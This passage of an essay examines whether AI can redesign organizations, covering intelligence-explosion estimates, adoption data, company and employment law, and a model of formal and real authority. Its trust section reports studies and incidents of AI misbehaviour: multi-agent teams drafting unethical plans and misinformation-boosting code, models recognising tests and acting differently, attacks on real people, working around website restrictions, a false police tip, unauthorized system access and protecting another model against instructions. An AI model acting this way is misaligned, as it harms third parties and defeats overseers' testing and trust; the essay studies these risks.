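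METR has found a similar difference between doing a task and judging what is worth doing. In METR's earlier tests, the length of task that AI can complete doubled about every four months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but METR's staff judged none of the new AI tests designed by models to be useful. Sayash Kapoor told reporters he was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work. Deciding how to divide a laboratory into teams requires the same kind of judgment.

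### Organization in models of an intelligence explosion

In a software-driven intelligence explosion, AI improves the software behind AI, the better AI makes further improvements, and progress keeps accelerating even without much more computing power. Whether this happens depends partly on what else the research needs.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model to estimate how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its assessment of Anthropic. The calculation goes as follows:

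1. AI capabilities depend on training compute (the computing power used to train a model) and on how efficiently the software uses it. If capabilities improve twice as fast without faster growth in compute, the software must be improving more than twice as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
2. Better software requires both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, then

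   pace of software progress = A × √(labour × experiment compute)

   where A is a constant. With no extra compute, tripling the pace requires nine times the labour, and doubling it requires four times.
3. Researchers find the easier improvements first, so keeping up the faster pace takes more and more labour. This brings Cotra's rough estimate to ten times.

Experiment compute and harder ideas are bottlenecks in this model, but organization isn't a separate input. It comes in indirectly when Cotra explains what "ten times the labour" means. A team of ten doesn't do ten times as much useful work per hour as one person, so Cotra asks readers to imagine each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside.

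By Amdahl's law, if meetings, reviews and waiting for decisions once took 20% of researchers' time and AI could not shorten them, researchers could become at most five times as productive. A tenfold gain is possible only if the work AI leaves unchanged used to take no more than 10% of their time. So if Cotra's estimate is right, either Anthropic never lost much time to such delays or AI has already reduced them. Staff say informally that they are getting about 12 times as much done, but people can easily misjudge their own productivity.

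Thomas Kwa, also of METR, applies similar reasoning to Anthropic's code. If engineers' other work is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise their output only up to a limit. For example, if coding once took half their time, they could at most double their output. Anthropic's engineers now add eight times as much code. So the other work may not be a strict bottleneck, or much of the extra code may be worth less because engineers try and discard more ideas. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the analysis.

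Organization fits naturally into the constant A in Cotra's model. If a better structure made the same people, agents and computers 20% more productive, that would help as much as 44% more labour, because 1.2² = 1.44. The 20% is invented, but the calculation shows that organization could matter a good deal once compute is scarce. A single improvement would raise the pace only once, so AI would have to keep finding better structures to keep accelerating research, and the gains might shrink as the worst delays disappeared.

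### Forecasts and current adoption

Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Patel's forecast changed mainly because AI had quickly come to solve hard problems in mathematics. Patel thinks the persistent search that worked in mathematics also suits AI research, since a laboratory can measure whether a new method improves a model.

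The results of restructuring a company take longer to measure. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, accepts that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, but argues that narrow skill at AI research would soon produce AI with much broader skills. If so, AI could become good at organizational design without much practice at it. It would still need access to each firm's informal knowledge and permission to act.

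Other forecasters disagree about timing. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who expects superintelligence in 2027, puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's forecast is slower, but his median date for full automation, 2040, is still only 14 years away, less than half the 30-year delay in the example. Someone who expects full automation by then must think that much of the economy will reorganize, or give way to new firms, far faster than factories reorganized after electricity arrived.

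So far, adoption is much less dramatic. About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). The share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37%.

These figures fit Narayanan and Kapoor's account, in which firms adopt a tool well before they reorganize enough to profit from it. They don't rule out a sudden change later. McKinsey's question also doesn't measure growth in the size of the effect, because a company that gains 1% counts the same as one that gains 20%. If new AI-run firms were starting to displace old ones, the first signs would be in market shares and closures, not in surveys of how many existing businesses use AI.

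Spending on AI has grown much faster than the number of companies that profit from it. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading AI companies' combined revenue (excluding Google's Gemini) grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Revenue shows that customers expect AI to be useful, but a firm can spend a lot on AI and still keep its old departments and approval steps.

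This spending also connects the two senses of takeoff. AI companies use their revenue to buy more compute, so if customers fail to reorganize and eventually cut their spending, AI research could slow down too. Faster redesign would give customers a reason to buy more AI, which would give AI companies more money for the next model.

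## Can AI be trusted to choose the structure?

Faster redesign helps an organization only if the new structures are good. Before letting an AI choose them, people need reason to believe that it is competent, that its aims match the organization's legitimate aims, and that they will notice its mistakes in time to reverse them. The word "legitimate" matters because an executive may ask for a plan that breaks the law or benefits them at the firm's expense. The evidence so far supports trusting AI to propose structures for people to check, but not to make the final choice.

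Trusting an AI to choose the structure requires confidence in its aims as well as its competence, because an able AI with the wrong aims would produce a plan that works well for the wrong purpose. Timing also matters because some changes are much harder to undo than others. A company can restore a reporting line in a day but may never get back a specialist who has found another job.

### Single agents and AI organizations

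The most direct evidence on aims comes from *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). It compared single agents with AI organizations running on the same model, using 12 tasks that set business goals against ethics. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, and they mainly tested its Claude models.

In ten of the tasks, a client asks a consultancy for a plan. Each task parallels conduct that a US agency penalized. For example, a bank wants more profit from its loans, as Countrywide Financial did before it paid $335 million to settle claims of discriminatory lending. In the task closest to a restructuring, a client wants to downsize. Its parallel is looser, a $192 million settlement by Coca-Cola over racial discrimination in pay, promotions and evaluations.

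In the AI consultancy, managers, specialists and interns emailed one another, and a communication director wrote the final proposal. The single agent received a list of the same roles and an instruction to simulate a discussion among them.

The other two tasks were to write software. One program had to recommend 50 news articles that would attract as many views as possible, using data in which false articles tended to get more views. The second had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

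Shen and colleagues ran the software on new data and counted views and false articles for the first program, and costs and missed sepsis cases for the second. For the consulting proposals, seven AI models from different companies rated business value and ethics separately from 1 to 7. The ethics questions came from Claude's constitution, Anthropic's published account of how Claude should behave, and covered matters such as discrimination, privacy and the right to work. All the scores were then converted to a scale from 0 to 1. The ethics score therefore measures how well a proposal follows one company's rules or, in the software tasks, how well a program avoids one specific harm.

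The business scores call for some caution because the graders considered value over only three months, rewarded the most aggressive timeline, and deducted points from proposals that switched to a more ethical problem. A lending plan that led to a $335 million settlement five years later would lose no points for it. The scoring therefore creates part of the conflict between business and ethics, and a high business score does not mean that the client would be better off in the long run.

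With Claude Opus 4.1, the AI organizations scored higher on business and lower on ethics than a single agent in all three settings. The table shows the organization's average score minus the single agent's for Opus 4.1 and the newer Opus 4.5.

| Tasks | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting | +0.550 | +0.062 | −0.483 | −0.045 |
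| News recommendations | +0.087 | +0.098 | −0.142 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.163 | +0.013 | −0.154 | −0.007 |

In one attempt at the lending task, a single agent refused to target vulnerable borrowers and suggested loans that would help customers build a credit history. It scored 2 out of 7 for business and 7 for ethics. An AI organization proposed finding customers in areas where households earned less than $45,000 and selling them loans with an 18-month refinancing cycle. It scored 5.5 for business and 2.5 for ethics.

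Single agents refused more often, and a refusal usually received nearly full marks for ethics. But refusals explain only about a fifth of the difference in the consulting tasks. When they are excluded, the difference falls from 2.92 to 2.27 points on the original seven-point scale.

Shen and colleagues also checked the AI graders against people. Raters recruited online read 74 of the Opus 4.1 proposals without knowing which system had written them. They had to judge what would happen if a company carried out the plan, and to give no credit for cautious wording. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave the organizations' proposals an average of 0.38 and the single agents' 0.72. The AI graders gave the same proposals 0.42 and 0.85, a larger difference in the same direction. Only one person rated each proposal, and none of the raters was an ethics specialist, so the check supports the direction of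 the result more than its size.

### Lost constraints and ignored objections

The agents' working records suggest two reasons for the difference. The first is that a manager agent divides the job into narrow subtasks, whereas a single agent works on the whole problem. A constraint that applies to the whole job can be lost if nobody includes it in each subtask. In the consultancy, agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, but those working on financial projections or web searches mostly added their part without comment.

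The news task provides a clear case. One single agent ranked articles by

score = expected engagement × (1 − 0.7 × risk of misinformation)

so that a doubtful article moved down the list. In an AI organization, one agent wrote documentation that promised to minimize misinformation, while another wrote the ranking program:

score = 0.7 × misinformation score + 0.3 × confidence

This moved doubtful articles up. False articles made up 88% of the organization's recommendations, compared with 20% of the single agent's. The error may have come more from poor coordination than from poor ethics, but the site's readers would have seen the same false articles.

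A restructuring could go wrong in the same way. One agent might calculate the savings from closing three offices and another might write the timetable, without either checking whether most of the people losing their jobs are over 55.

The second reason is that objections did not reach the final proposal. Some consultancy agents emailed concerns to colleagues, who ignored the concerns and then stopped writing to the agents who had raised them. The communication director therefore heard mainly from agents willing to go ahead. Other agents added a warning to a harmful idea instead of rejecting it. In one software run, a reviewer approved a strategy that maximized misinformation, although it had written a more balanced program itself.

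A team's structure made little difference to its business and ethics scores. Shen and colleagues sampled 90 AI consultancies with 3 to 16 agents, including hierarchies, flat teams, teams built around a central agent, and random networks. Hierarchies and centralized teams scored slightly lower on both. The agents' instructions mattered more, since ethics scores fell as more agents had orders to ignore ethics. An AI that reorganized its own team into any of these common structures would probably not have solved the problem. A structure designed to carry objections to the top might do better.

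Changing the model made a large difference in two of the three settings. The researchers separated the effect of working as an organization from the effect of the newer model. For consulting, the ethics gap with Opus 4.5 is the old gap plus the amount that the new model closed:

−0.483 + 0.438 = −0.045

In the news task, Opus 4.5 raised the ethics scores of single agents and organizations by the same 0.213, so the gap between them remained. Even in consulting, a few of the newer model's organizations wrote proposals on opening a car plant and influencing an election that scored very low on ethics. A company that restructures only once could end up with one of these organizations, so a good average offers it limited reassurance.

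The OpenAI models showed no consistent gap between single agents and organizations. With GPT-4.1, both had low ethics scores. GPT-5 mini's agents often misformatted their emails, so its organizations did worse than single agents on business. Shen and colleagues also graded the GPT models against OpenAI's published rules and found differences in only some of the tasks. So AI organizations are not always less ethical than single agents. All of these models are also well behind current ones. But a firm still can't infer how a team will behave from tests of one agent, and should test the arrangement it plans to use.

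The experiment also shows why it matters whose aims an AI serves. The bank's executives might well have preferred the AI organization's plan, because it did what they asked, while the customers would have preferred the single agent's refusal. Staff and owners may have good reason not to trust an AI that carries out every request from the executive in charge.

### Conflicts of interest

A human adviser has a conflict of interest when something other than the client's interests could influence the advice. An AI has no income to protect, but its training could still bias its advice. It might favour structures that rely on AI, agree too readily with the executive it advises, or promote the products of the company that sells it.

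There is good evidence that models overrate AI. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) asked 11 models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, for lists of five recommendations about study, careers, investments and new businesses. AI appeared in 75% of the lists, usually in first place. That could be sound advice, and the questions were about the best options at the moment, which makes models more likely to mention AI.

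Their salary test is more convincing because it compares the models' estimates with real salaries. Trabelsi and colleagues paired AI-related jobs with others in the same occupation, state, industry and pay level, then swapped only the job titles. An AI-related title raised the models' salary estimates by 10.2%, but the real AI jobs paid only 2.7% more. The models therefore overstated the relative pay of AI jobs by about 7% (1.102 / 1.027 ≈ 1.07). The models were run with reasoning switched off or kept to a minimum, so a model allowed to reason for longer might do better.

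The experiment did not cover organizational design, so it is conjecture that the same bias extends to it. If it does, it would matter mainly in close decisions. Suppose a claims department run by people would save an insurer $1 million a year and one run by AI would save $950,000. An AI that overrated the AI-run department by 7% would put its savings at about $1,017,000 and recommend the worse structure. If the AI-run department would save only $900,000, the same bias would not change the recommendation. Some models' preference for an existing business, as in the battery simulation, could also counteract this bias.

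AI may also be biased towards text written by AI. *AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024) found that when models chose between descriptions of products or research papers, they mostly picked those written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over those written by people. A model with this bias might choose another AI's restructuring plan over one from the staff because of how it is written. However, the tests used very old models, and style might matter less when the plans differ in substance.

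A reanalysis of those results, *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), found no detectable preference among models for their own text over other models' text. This is weak evidence against bias toward a vendor, since judging writing is very different from recommending a product. A vendor that charges by use still has a motive to encourage structures with many agents, which can use far more tokens than a single agent. It is conjecture that this motive biases any vendor's model. A firm could test for such bias by swapping the vendors' names in otherwise identical requests, as Trabelsi and colleagues did with job titles.

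The evidence on flattery is less direct. Developers train models partly on people's preferences, and Trabelsi and colleagues note that this favours answers that seem agreeable. In the lending task, the bank asked for strategies it could defend against claims of predatory lending, and the AI organization added a plan for the paperwork. The shop manager Luna recommended a dismissal only after Andon Labs gave it more guidance. Luna may have learned from the guidance or just done what Andon Labs seemed to want.

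None of this shows that an AI would avoid blaming the executive who commissioned a reorganization. A board could test for this by submitting the same records twice, once in the chief executive's name and once in a department head's. If the AI blames the department in the first report and top management in the second, the board should not trust either report.

### Human consultants and managers

Human advisers also have conflicts of interest, and some are easier to demonstrate than an AI's. A consultant may want the executive's next contract, or may gain from recommending a longer project. Managers protect their own departments, and most of the consultants in Worren and colleagues' survey had often found this. Chief executives hold on to poor acquisitions that their successors sell. A biased AI could still give better advice than any of these people.

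Boards have long experience of people's conflicts of interest. They expect a sales director to defend the sales department, and can discount the argument or ask someone from another department. They would find it harder to anticipate that an AI will exaggerate the value of a job because of a word in its title.

An AI's bias can also affect many firms at once. If a thousand insurers all consult one model, they may all make the same mistake, whereas some of the errors of a thousand human advisers would cancel out across the industry. Using models from several vendors would help only if the models had different biases, but all 11 models in the salary test overrated AI jobs compared with the matched ones. Human consultants also copy each other's ideas, so the difference between them and AI is one of degree.

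### What testing can establish

A firm could test an AI for such biases before giving it any power. Tests can measure competence fairly well, but a model's aims are harder to measure because it may behave differently when it recognizes a test. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of its aims and conduct.

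Anthropic's audits try to measure whether a model acts on the possibility that it is being tested, not just whether it considers it. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) notes that 43% of the audit records for Mythos 5.2 linked awareness of a test to a specific choice by the model, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema criticizes Anthropic for saying little about how the awareness changed those choices, or even whether it made them better or worse.

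Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI models, warns that a model capable of deception could appear harmless in a test and act differently in use. An invented example shows how much this could weaken a good result. Suppose a board thinks there is a 10% chance that an AI has unacceptable aims. An AI with acceptable aims passes the test 95% of the time. One with unacceptable aims passes 30% of the time if it can't recognize a test, but 90% of the time if it can. After a pass, the chance of unacceptable aims is

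- without recognition: (0.10 × 0.30) / (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 3.4%
- with recognition: (0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 9.5%

In the second case, the board has learned almost nothing.

In July 2026, during an AISI test of cybersecurity skills, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such conduct as important evidence even if the model thinks nothing is real.

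The model's actions didn't match its answers, so interviewing an AI about its values may not reveal how it will act. An insurer that asks an AI whether it would be wrong to dismiss people for their age will probably get a good answer, but the insurer has to check the lists the AI draws up to learn whom it would dismiss.

How AI behaves outside tests is also evidence of whether it can be trusted. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes actions that Claude took on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found did minimal harm.

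People can be slow to notice such actions. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder while inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026).

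An earlier and more serious incident took longer to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during tests. This one happened in January, but Anthropic found it only in August because its first search missed some of the records. A wider search of about 481 million records found no other case as serious, so such incidents appear to be rare. But a bad reporting line is harder to spot in a log than an intrusion, and if a flawed restructuring went unnoticed for as long, the company could already have dismissed staff and closed their offices.

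A long record of real decisions would be better evidence than tests alone. To be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of an AI's structures fail seriously, a firm would need to see 59 structures in a row without a serious failure, because 0.95^59 ≈ 0.048. An AI that advised many firms could reach 59 much sooner than a human adviser. But each result takes a year or more to judge, and by then the vendor may have replaced the model. Behaviour changed so much between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 that a record for one would have been a poor guide to the other.

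### The case for trusting AI more than people

An AI with some bias can still deserve more trust than the managers who would otherwise choose the structure, but only if it is less biased than they are or easier to correct. Its advocates can point out that it is consistent, can be inspected, and has no career at stake.

A board can test an AI's consistency by giving it the same case 100 times, changing the names, ages or departments, and seeing whether the plan changes. This wouldn't work as well with a manager, who would remember the first answer and try to stick to it. The test can expose a bias that nobody would notice in a single conversation. It can also expose unreliability, since a model that solved an APEX-Agents task once often failed it on another attempt. If the plans differ, the board at least knows that it shouldn't rely on any one of them.

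AI is also easier to inspect than a human chief executive. A company can keep a record of everything an agent reads and writes, and researchers can partly examine the model's internal workings, as Anthropic does when it looks for signs of test awareness. But an agent's written reasons may be wrong, as they often were with Mythos 5, and AISI finds that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are getting weaker.

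AI's greatest advantage in a reorganization may be that it has no career to protect. It could recommend closing a department that it had proposed a year earlier without losing status or pay. But it may not be neutral about everything. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes tests in which models acted against their instructions for reasons of their own, such as to protect another model. These case studies show that this can happen, but not how often. The idea that an AI would protect other AI agents in a real restructuring is conjecture, but a firm that plans to replace some of its agents should not assume that it wouldn't.

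An AI with nothing to lose also has one less reason to be careful. Repeating the question or reading the records protects a firm only if someone does it before the change takes effect. AI's advantages over people are therefore greater when it drafts a plan for others to examine than when it can carry out the plan immediately.

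## Whose consent does the law require?

Company law in the United States, Britain and Germany lets an AI write a restructuring plan, but people have to adopt the plan and answer for it. If the plan cuts jobs, employment law requires people to take further steps, such as holding talks with staff representatives or giving advance notice. Most of these steps can only delay a plan rather than block it.

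### Company directors

Many large American companies are registered in Delaware. The Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* puts a company's business under the board's direction and requires every director to be a "natural person", meaning a human. A company's founding certificate can give the board's powers to someone else, but only to a "person or persons", and an AI is not legally a person. California and Nevada also require human directors, according to CalCorporateLaw's *Why Your Next Director Might Not Be An LLC*.

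A board can still delegate a great deal. Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 141* explains that it can give almost all of its authority to committees, but their members are directors and therefore people. It can also leave daily management to executives, who may use software. In *Grimes v. Donald* (1996), Delaware's supreme court accepted a very broad delegation of power to a chief executive, but directors may not abandon their duty to oversee the company. A Delaware board could therefore probably let an AI move tasks between departments within set limits, provided the directors supervise it and can take the power back. The board could not lawfully let the AI set the whole structure and learn of the result only afterwards.

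Britain's written rule is less strict. Section 155 of the Companies Act 2006, in force since October 2008, requires a company to have at least one human director. Another company can also be a director, but an AI can't, because it isn't a legal person. Section 173 requires directors to exercise independent judgment, so a human director who simply passes on an AI's instructions risks breaking the law.

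In a note in the Hastings Law Journal, Daeenabi argues that American companies should be free to appoint AI directors alongside human ones, since business law normally leaves such choices to the parties. The main difficulty is liability. Shareholders can sue a human director who neglects the job, but an AI has no money to pay damages, so the law would have to make someone else responsible for its votes.

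### An AI on the board in Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan's government has already given an AI a vote on the board of Samruk-Kazyna, the sovereign wealth fund it wholly owns. The AI, called SKAI, joined the board on 26 September 2025, and Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) announced it on 2 October as an independent member with voting rights. SKAI runs on a Kazakh language model and draws on regulations, internal documents and the board's decisions since 2008.

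*Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine* (Marabai, 2025) reports that SKAI can vote on strategic, financial and governance decisions. These include board decisions on share sales, on raising the fund's liabilities by 10% or more of its equity, and on putting a quarter or more of its assets into other companies.

That list comes from Ospanov (2025), in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, a law firm's analysis that casts doubt on SKAI's legal standing. Kazakhstan's law on joint-stock companies allows only natural persons to be directors. When an association of minority shareholders objected, the fund pointed to a special law under which the government elects the board. Ospanov replies that this law settles only who elects the directors, so the general rule on who is eligible should still apply.

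Directors are not allowed to delegate their job, but somebody has to upload SKAI's documents and might have to sign its ballot when the board votes by post. A court could treat that as delegation. Ospanov advises investors to get a written promise of compensation in case a court overturns a decision that SKAI took part in. International Holding Company, in Abu Dhabi, avoided these questions by making its AI an observer, which can comment at board meetings.

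SKAI kept its seat into 2026. Samruk-Kazyna's *Annual Report 2025* reports that SKAI took part in six board meetings. A stock exchange notice, KASE's *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed* (2026), counted "eight people" on the board in May, a total that includes SKAI. But Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* lists four independent directors, all human, and describes SKAI only as a member. If the board decides by a majority of all eight members, SKAI's vote can change the outcome only when the seven human members split four to three. No published account describes a decision that SKAI's vote changed, and Fergana News has asked whether the appointment was a publicity stunt.

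*Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna* (Kemelova, 2026) reports that on 1 December 2026 the fund got a new human head and President Tokayev called for major reform. The president wants the reform and a review of the fund's performance by March 2027, with an emphasis on adopting AI, according to Ак Жайык's *Работу руководства «Самрук-Қазына» проверят до 31 марта 2027 года по поручению Токаева*. There are no reports of a change to SKAI's board seat. After 14 months with an AI on the board, the push for reform still came from the head of state and coincided with a change of human leadership.

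### Notice and consultation

Employment law matters more than company law once a plan includes dismissals. Four sets of rules show the range:

| Rule | When it applies | Time it adds | Can it stop a plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Works Constitution Act (1972, with AI provisions since June 2021) | A substantial change to a business with more than 20 employees and a works council | Talks with no fixed limit, often lasting months | No, though some courts order a pause |
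| EU Collective Redundancies Directive (1998) | For example, at least 30 dismissals within 30 days at a site with 300 or more workers | Consultation, then 30 days after notice to a public authority, which countries may let the authority extend to 60 | No |
| US WARN Act (in force since 1989) | An employer with at least 100 workers closes a unit employing 50 or more, or lays off 50 or more who make up a third of a site | 60 days | No |
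| California's version (amended September 2026) | 50 or more layoffs within 30 days at a site with 75 or more workers | 60 days | No |

Employees elect a works council to represent them within a firm. Under the German Act, the employer must fully inform the council of a planned restructuring in good time and discuss the plan with it. The two sides first try to agree on whether, when and how the change will happen. If they fail, either can take the dispute to a conciliation board, which has equal numbers from both sides and a neutral chair. The board can't prohibit the restructuring, but it can impose a "social plan", which usually means severance pay. An employer who goes ahead without seriously trying to reach an agreement owes compensation to those who lose their jobs.

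The EU directive also requires talks "with a view to reaching an agreement" on ways to avoid dismissals and reduce the harm. In the *Junk* case (2005), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an employer may give notice of dismissal only after it has consulted the workers' representatives and notified the authority. An employer cannot excuse a breach of these duties by saying that its parent company made the decision and withheld the information. Presumably, it also could not excuse a breach by saying that an AI made the decision and nobody knows why.

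American employers have to announce mass layoffs in advance but don't have to negotiate them. California Legislature's *SB 951*, a committee analysis, puts the cost of breaking the federal notice rule at up to 60 days of back pay and benefits for each employee. An employer that accepts this cost can send people home and start using the new structure immediately.

### Laws about AI in employment

Newer laws regulate how employers use AI to make decisions about workers. The EU's AI Act (2024) classifies AI as "high-risk" if employers use it to decide on promotions, dismissals or the terms of a job, to monitor performance, or to allocate tasks according to people's behaviour or traits. Employers may use such systems, but they must tell workers and their representatives beforehand and have competent people with real authority oversee them. This category includes an AI that ranks employees for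 dismissal, but may not include one that compares organizational structures using only the flow of work.

These duties do not apply yet. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (Cuatrecasas, 2026) describes an amendment, published on 24 July 2026, that changed the timetable. The National Law Review reports that the date for employment systems moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Until then, the main EU protection is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, in force since May 2018. With some exceptions, it gives people the right not to be subject to significant decisions that a computer makes alone. The Amsterdam court relied on Article 22 when it ruled against Uber.

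The Platform Work Directive (2024) is stricter but covers far fewer people. It requires a human to make any decision to suspend or end a worker's account or contract, and gives the worker a right to an explanation and a review. It covers only people who work through digital labour platforms, such as delivery riders and drivers, and not, for example, a clerk at an insurer, even if the insurer's AI assigns all the clerk's tasks. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law.

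California took two attempts to pass a law on automated dismissals. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, known as the No Robo Bosses Act, on 13 October 2025. He objected that it imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on firms using even harmless tools, according to HR Dive. Unions kept pressing Newsom and linked the issue to their support for any presidential bid he might make. On 30 September 2026, he signed seven of the nine AI bills they wanted, according to Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*.

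One of the seven was a narrower version of the vetoed bill. GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces the law, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. An employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If it relies primarily on one, a person must corroborate the decision, using either the data behind the system's result or other evidence such as personnel files, and the employer must tell the employee. The penalty is $500 per violation, so penalties for 60 unlawful dismissals could total as little as $30,000, although a court can also order other relief. The bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) shows that an earlier draft let workers sue for damages themselves, but legislators removed that provision.

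A second law adds to the 60-day notice. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), an employer whose layoffs are largely due to automation must list the jobs affected, the work that AI will take over and the type of AI. The law sets no start date, so it should take effect on 1 January 2027. It covers AI that replaces workers but not AI that only designs the reorganization. If an AI recommends merging two departments that do the same work, and people continue to do that work, the employer does not have to mention the AI in the notice.

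### Merging two departments in Germany

Suppose a German limited company has 400 employees at one site and a works council. An AI proposes merging billing with customer service and dismissing 60 people. The AI may lawfully analyse the work, draft the plan, calculate severance pay and prepare every document. The law still requires these human acts:

| Human act | Time it adds | Power to stop the plan |
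|---|---|---|
| The works council agrees to any software that can monitor staff, if the AI needs it for its diagnosis | No fixed limit | Can block the software unless a conciliation board overrules it |
| The managing directors, who must be natural persons, adopt the plan | Up to them | Yes |
| The directors inform the works council and its economic committee, then negotiate over the restructuring | No fixed limit, often months | No |
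| Both sides agree on a social plan, or a conciliation board imposes one | Usually part of the same talks | No, but it can make the plan more expensive |
| Managers choose whom to dismiss, taking account of age, length of service, dependants and disability | Days or weeks | The works council can block general selection guidelines until a conciliation board decides |
| The works council considers transfers of staff who stay but get substantially different jobs | A week | Can refuse on limited grounds, after which a court decides |
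| The employer consults the works council on the mass dismissal and notifies the employment agency | A month after notification, or up to two if the agency extends it | No |
| The works council gives its opinion on each dismissal | Up to a week | No, but a dismissal without this step is void |
| Public authorities consider dismissals of severely disabled or pregnant employees | Often a month or more | Yes, for those employees |
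| An authorized person signs each dismissal on paper | Hours | No, if the directors can appoint another signatory |

The works council's strongest right applies before the firm has a plan. An AI that reads staff emails to learn who works with whom is software that can monitor employees, so the firm needs the council's agreement to use it, even just to diagnose the problem. Since June 2021, a works council that has to assess an AI system has also had the right to an outside expert at the employer's expense.

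The individual hearings add a week to the talks. If the talks take three months, the whole process takes a little over six months for an employee with eight years' service, who gets three months' notice. It takes more than ten months for an employee with 20 years' service, who gets seven months' notice. The employment agency's one-month wait adds no time here because it runs during the notice period. Employees have three weeks to challenge a dismissal, and a labour court can reverse it, but the court would not undo the merger. An AI that drafted all the paperwork in an afternoon would shorten the process by days or weeks.

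### Protection or obstruction

Employees often want the delay because they could lose their income to a mistake in a plan they never saw, while the firm keeps most of the gain if the plan works. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* presents California's law as a way to prevent abuses. Talks can also improve a plan. A works council might know that billing staff settle disputes by phone and that these disputes never appear in the records. Severance pay can also make people less determined to resist.

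California Farm Bureau's *Automated Decision-Making System, Tech Displacement Notification Bills Clear Senate* (2026) opposed both Californian bills and warned of new compliance duties and legal liability for employers. A firm that expects cuts to be slow and expensive may hire fewer people, and the people it would have hired have no say in the negotiations. Delay can also hurt the staff who stay if the firm loses customers while it negotiates.

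The case for requiring consultation is stronger than the case for requiring notice alone. Sixty days' warning gives American workers time to look for another job, but it gives nobody a formal chance to correct the plan. Talks with a German works council provide that chance, although the council can also use them to hold out for more money when the plan is sound.

Some of these costs fall mainly on established firms. Germany exempts most companies in their first four years from an imposed social plan for dismissals, and a new firm with no staff has nobody to consult. The law may therefore make replacing an old firm cheaper relative to reorganizing it.

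## What control do people keep in practice?

The law usually requires a person to approve a restructuring, but that person may have little influence over what the plan contains. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) uses a model of a boss and a subordinate to explain how this happens.

### Who knows enough to decide

The subordinate looks into several possible projects, which at first seem identical to him and his boss. The boss learns what each project is worth with probability E, and the subordinate does with probability e. If the boss learns this, she picks her own favourite. If only the subordinate does, he recommends his favourite, and she approves it because that is better than guessing. So with probability (1 − E)e, he has the real authority, although she could still refuse.

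Now suppose the boss is a chief executive and the subordinate is an adviser on restructuring. At first, the adviser is a person, and managers keep the chief executive well informed. Later, the firm removes many of those managers and uses an AI adviser that knows more. With invented figures, the change looks like this:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive's chance of knowing enough (E) | 0.6 | 0.1 |
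| Adviser's chance of knowing enough (e) | 0.7 | 0.95 |
| Chief executive decides in effect | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Adviser decides in effect | 0.28 | 0.855 |
| Neither knows enough, so nothing changes | 0.12 | 0.045 |

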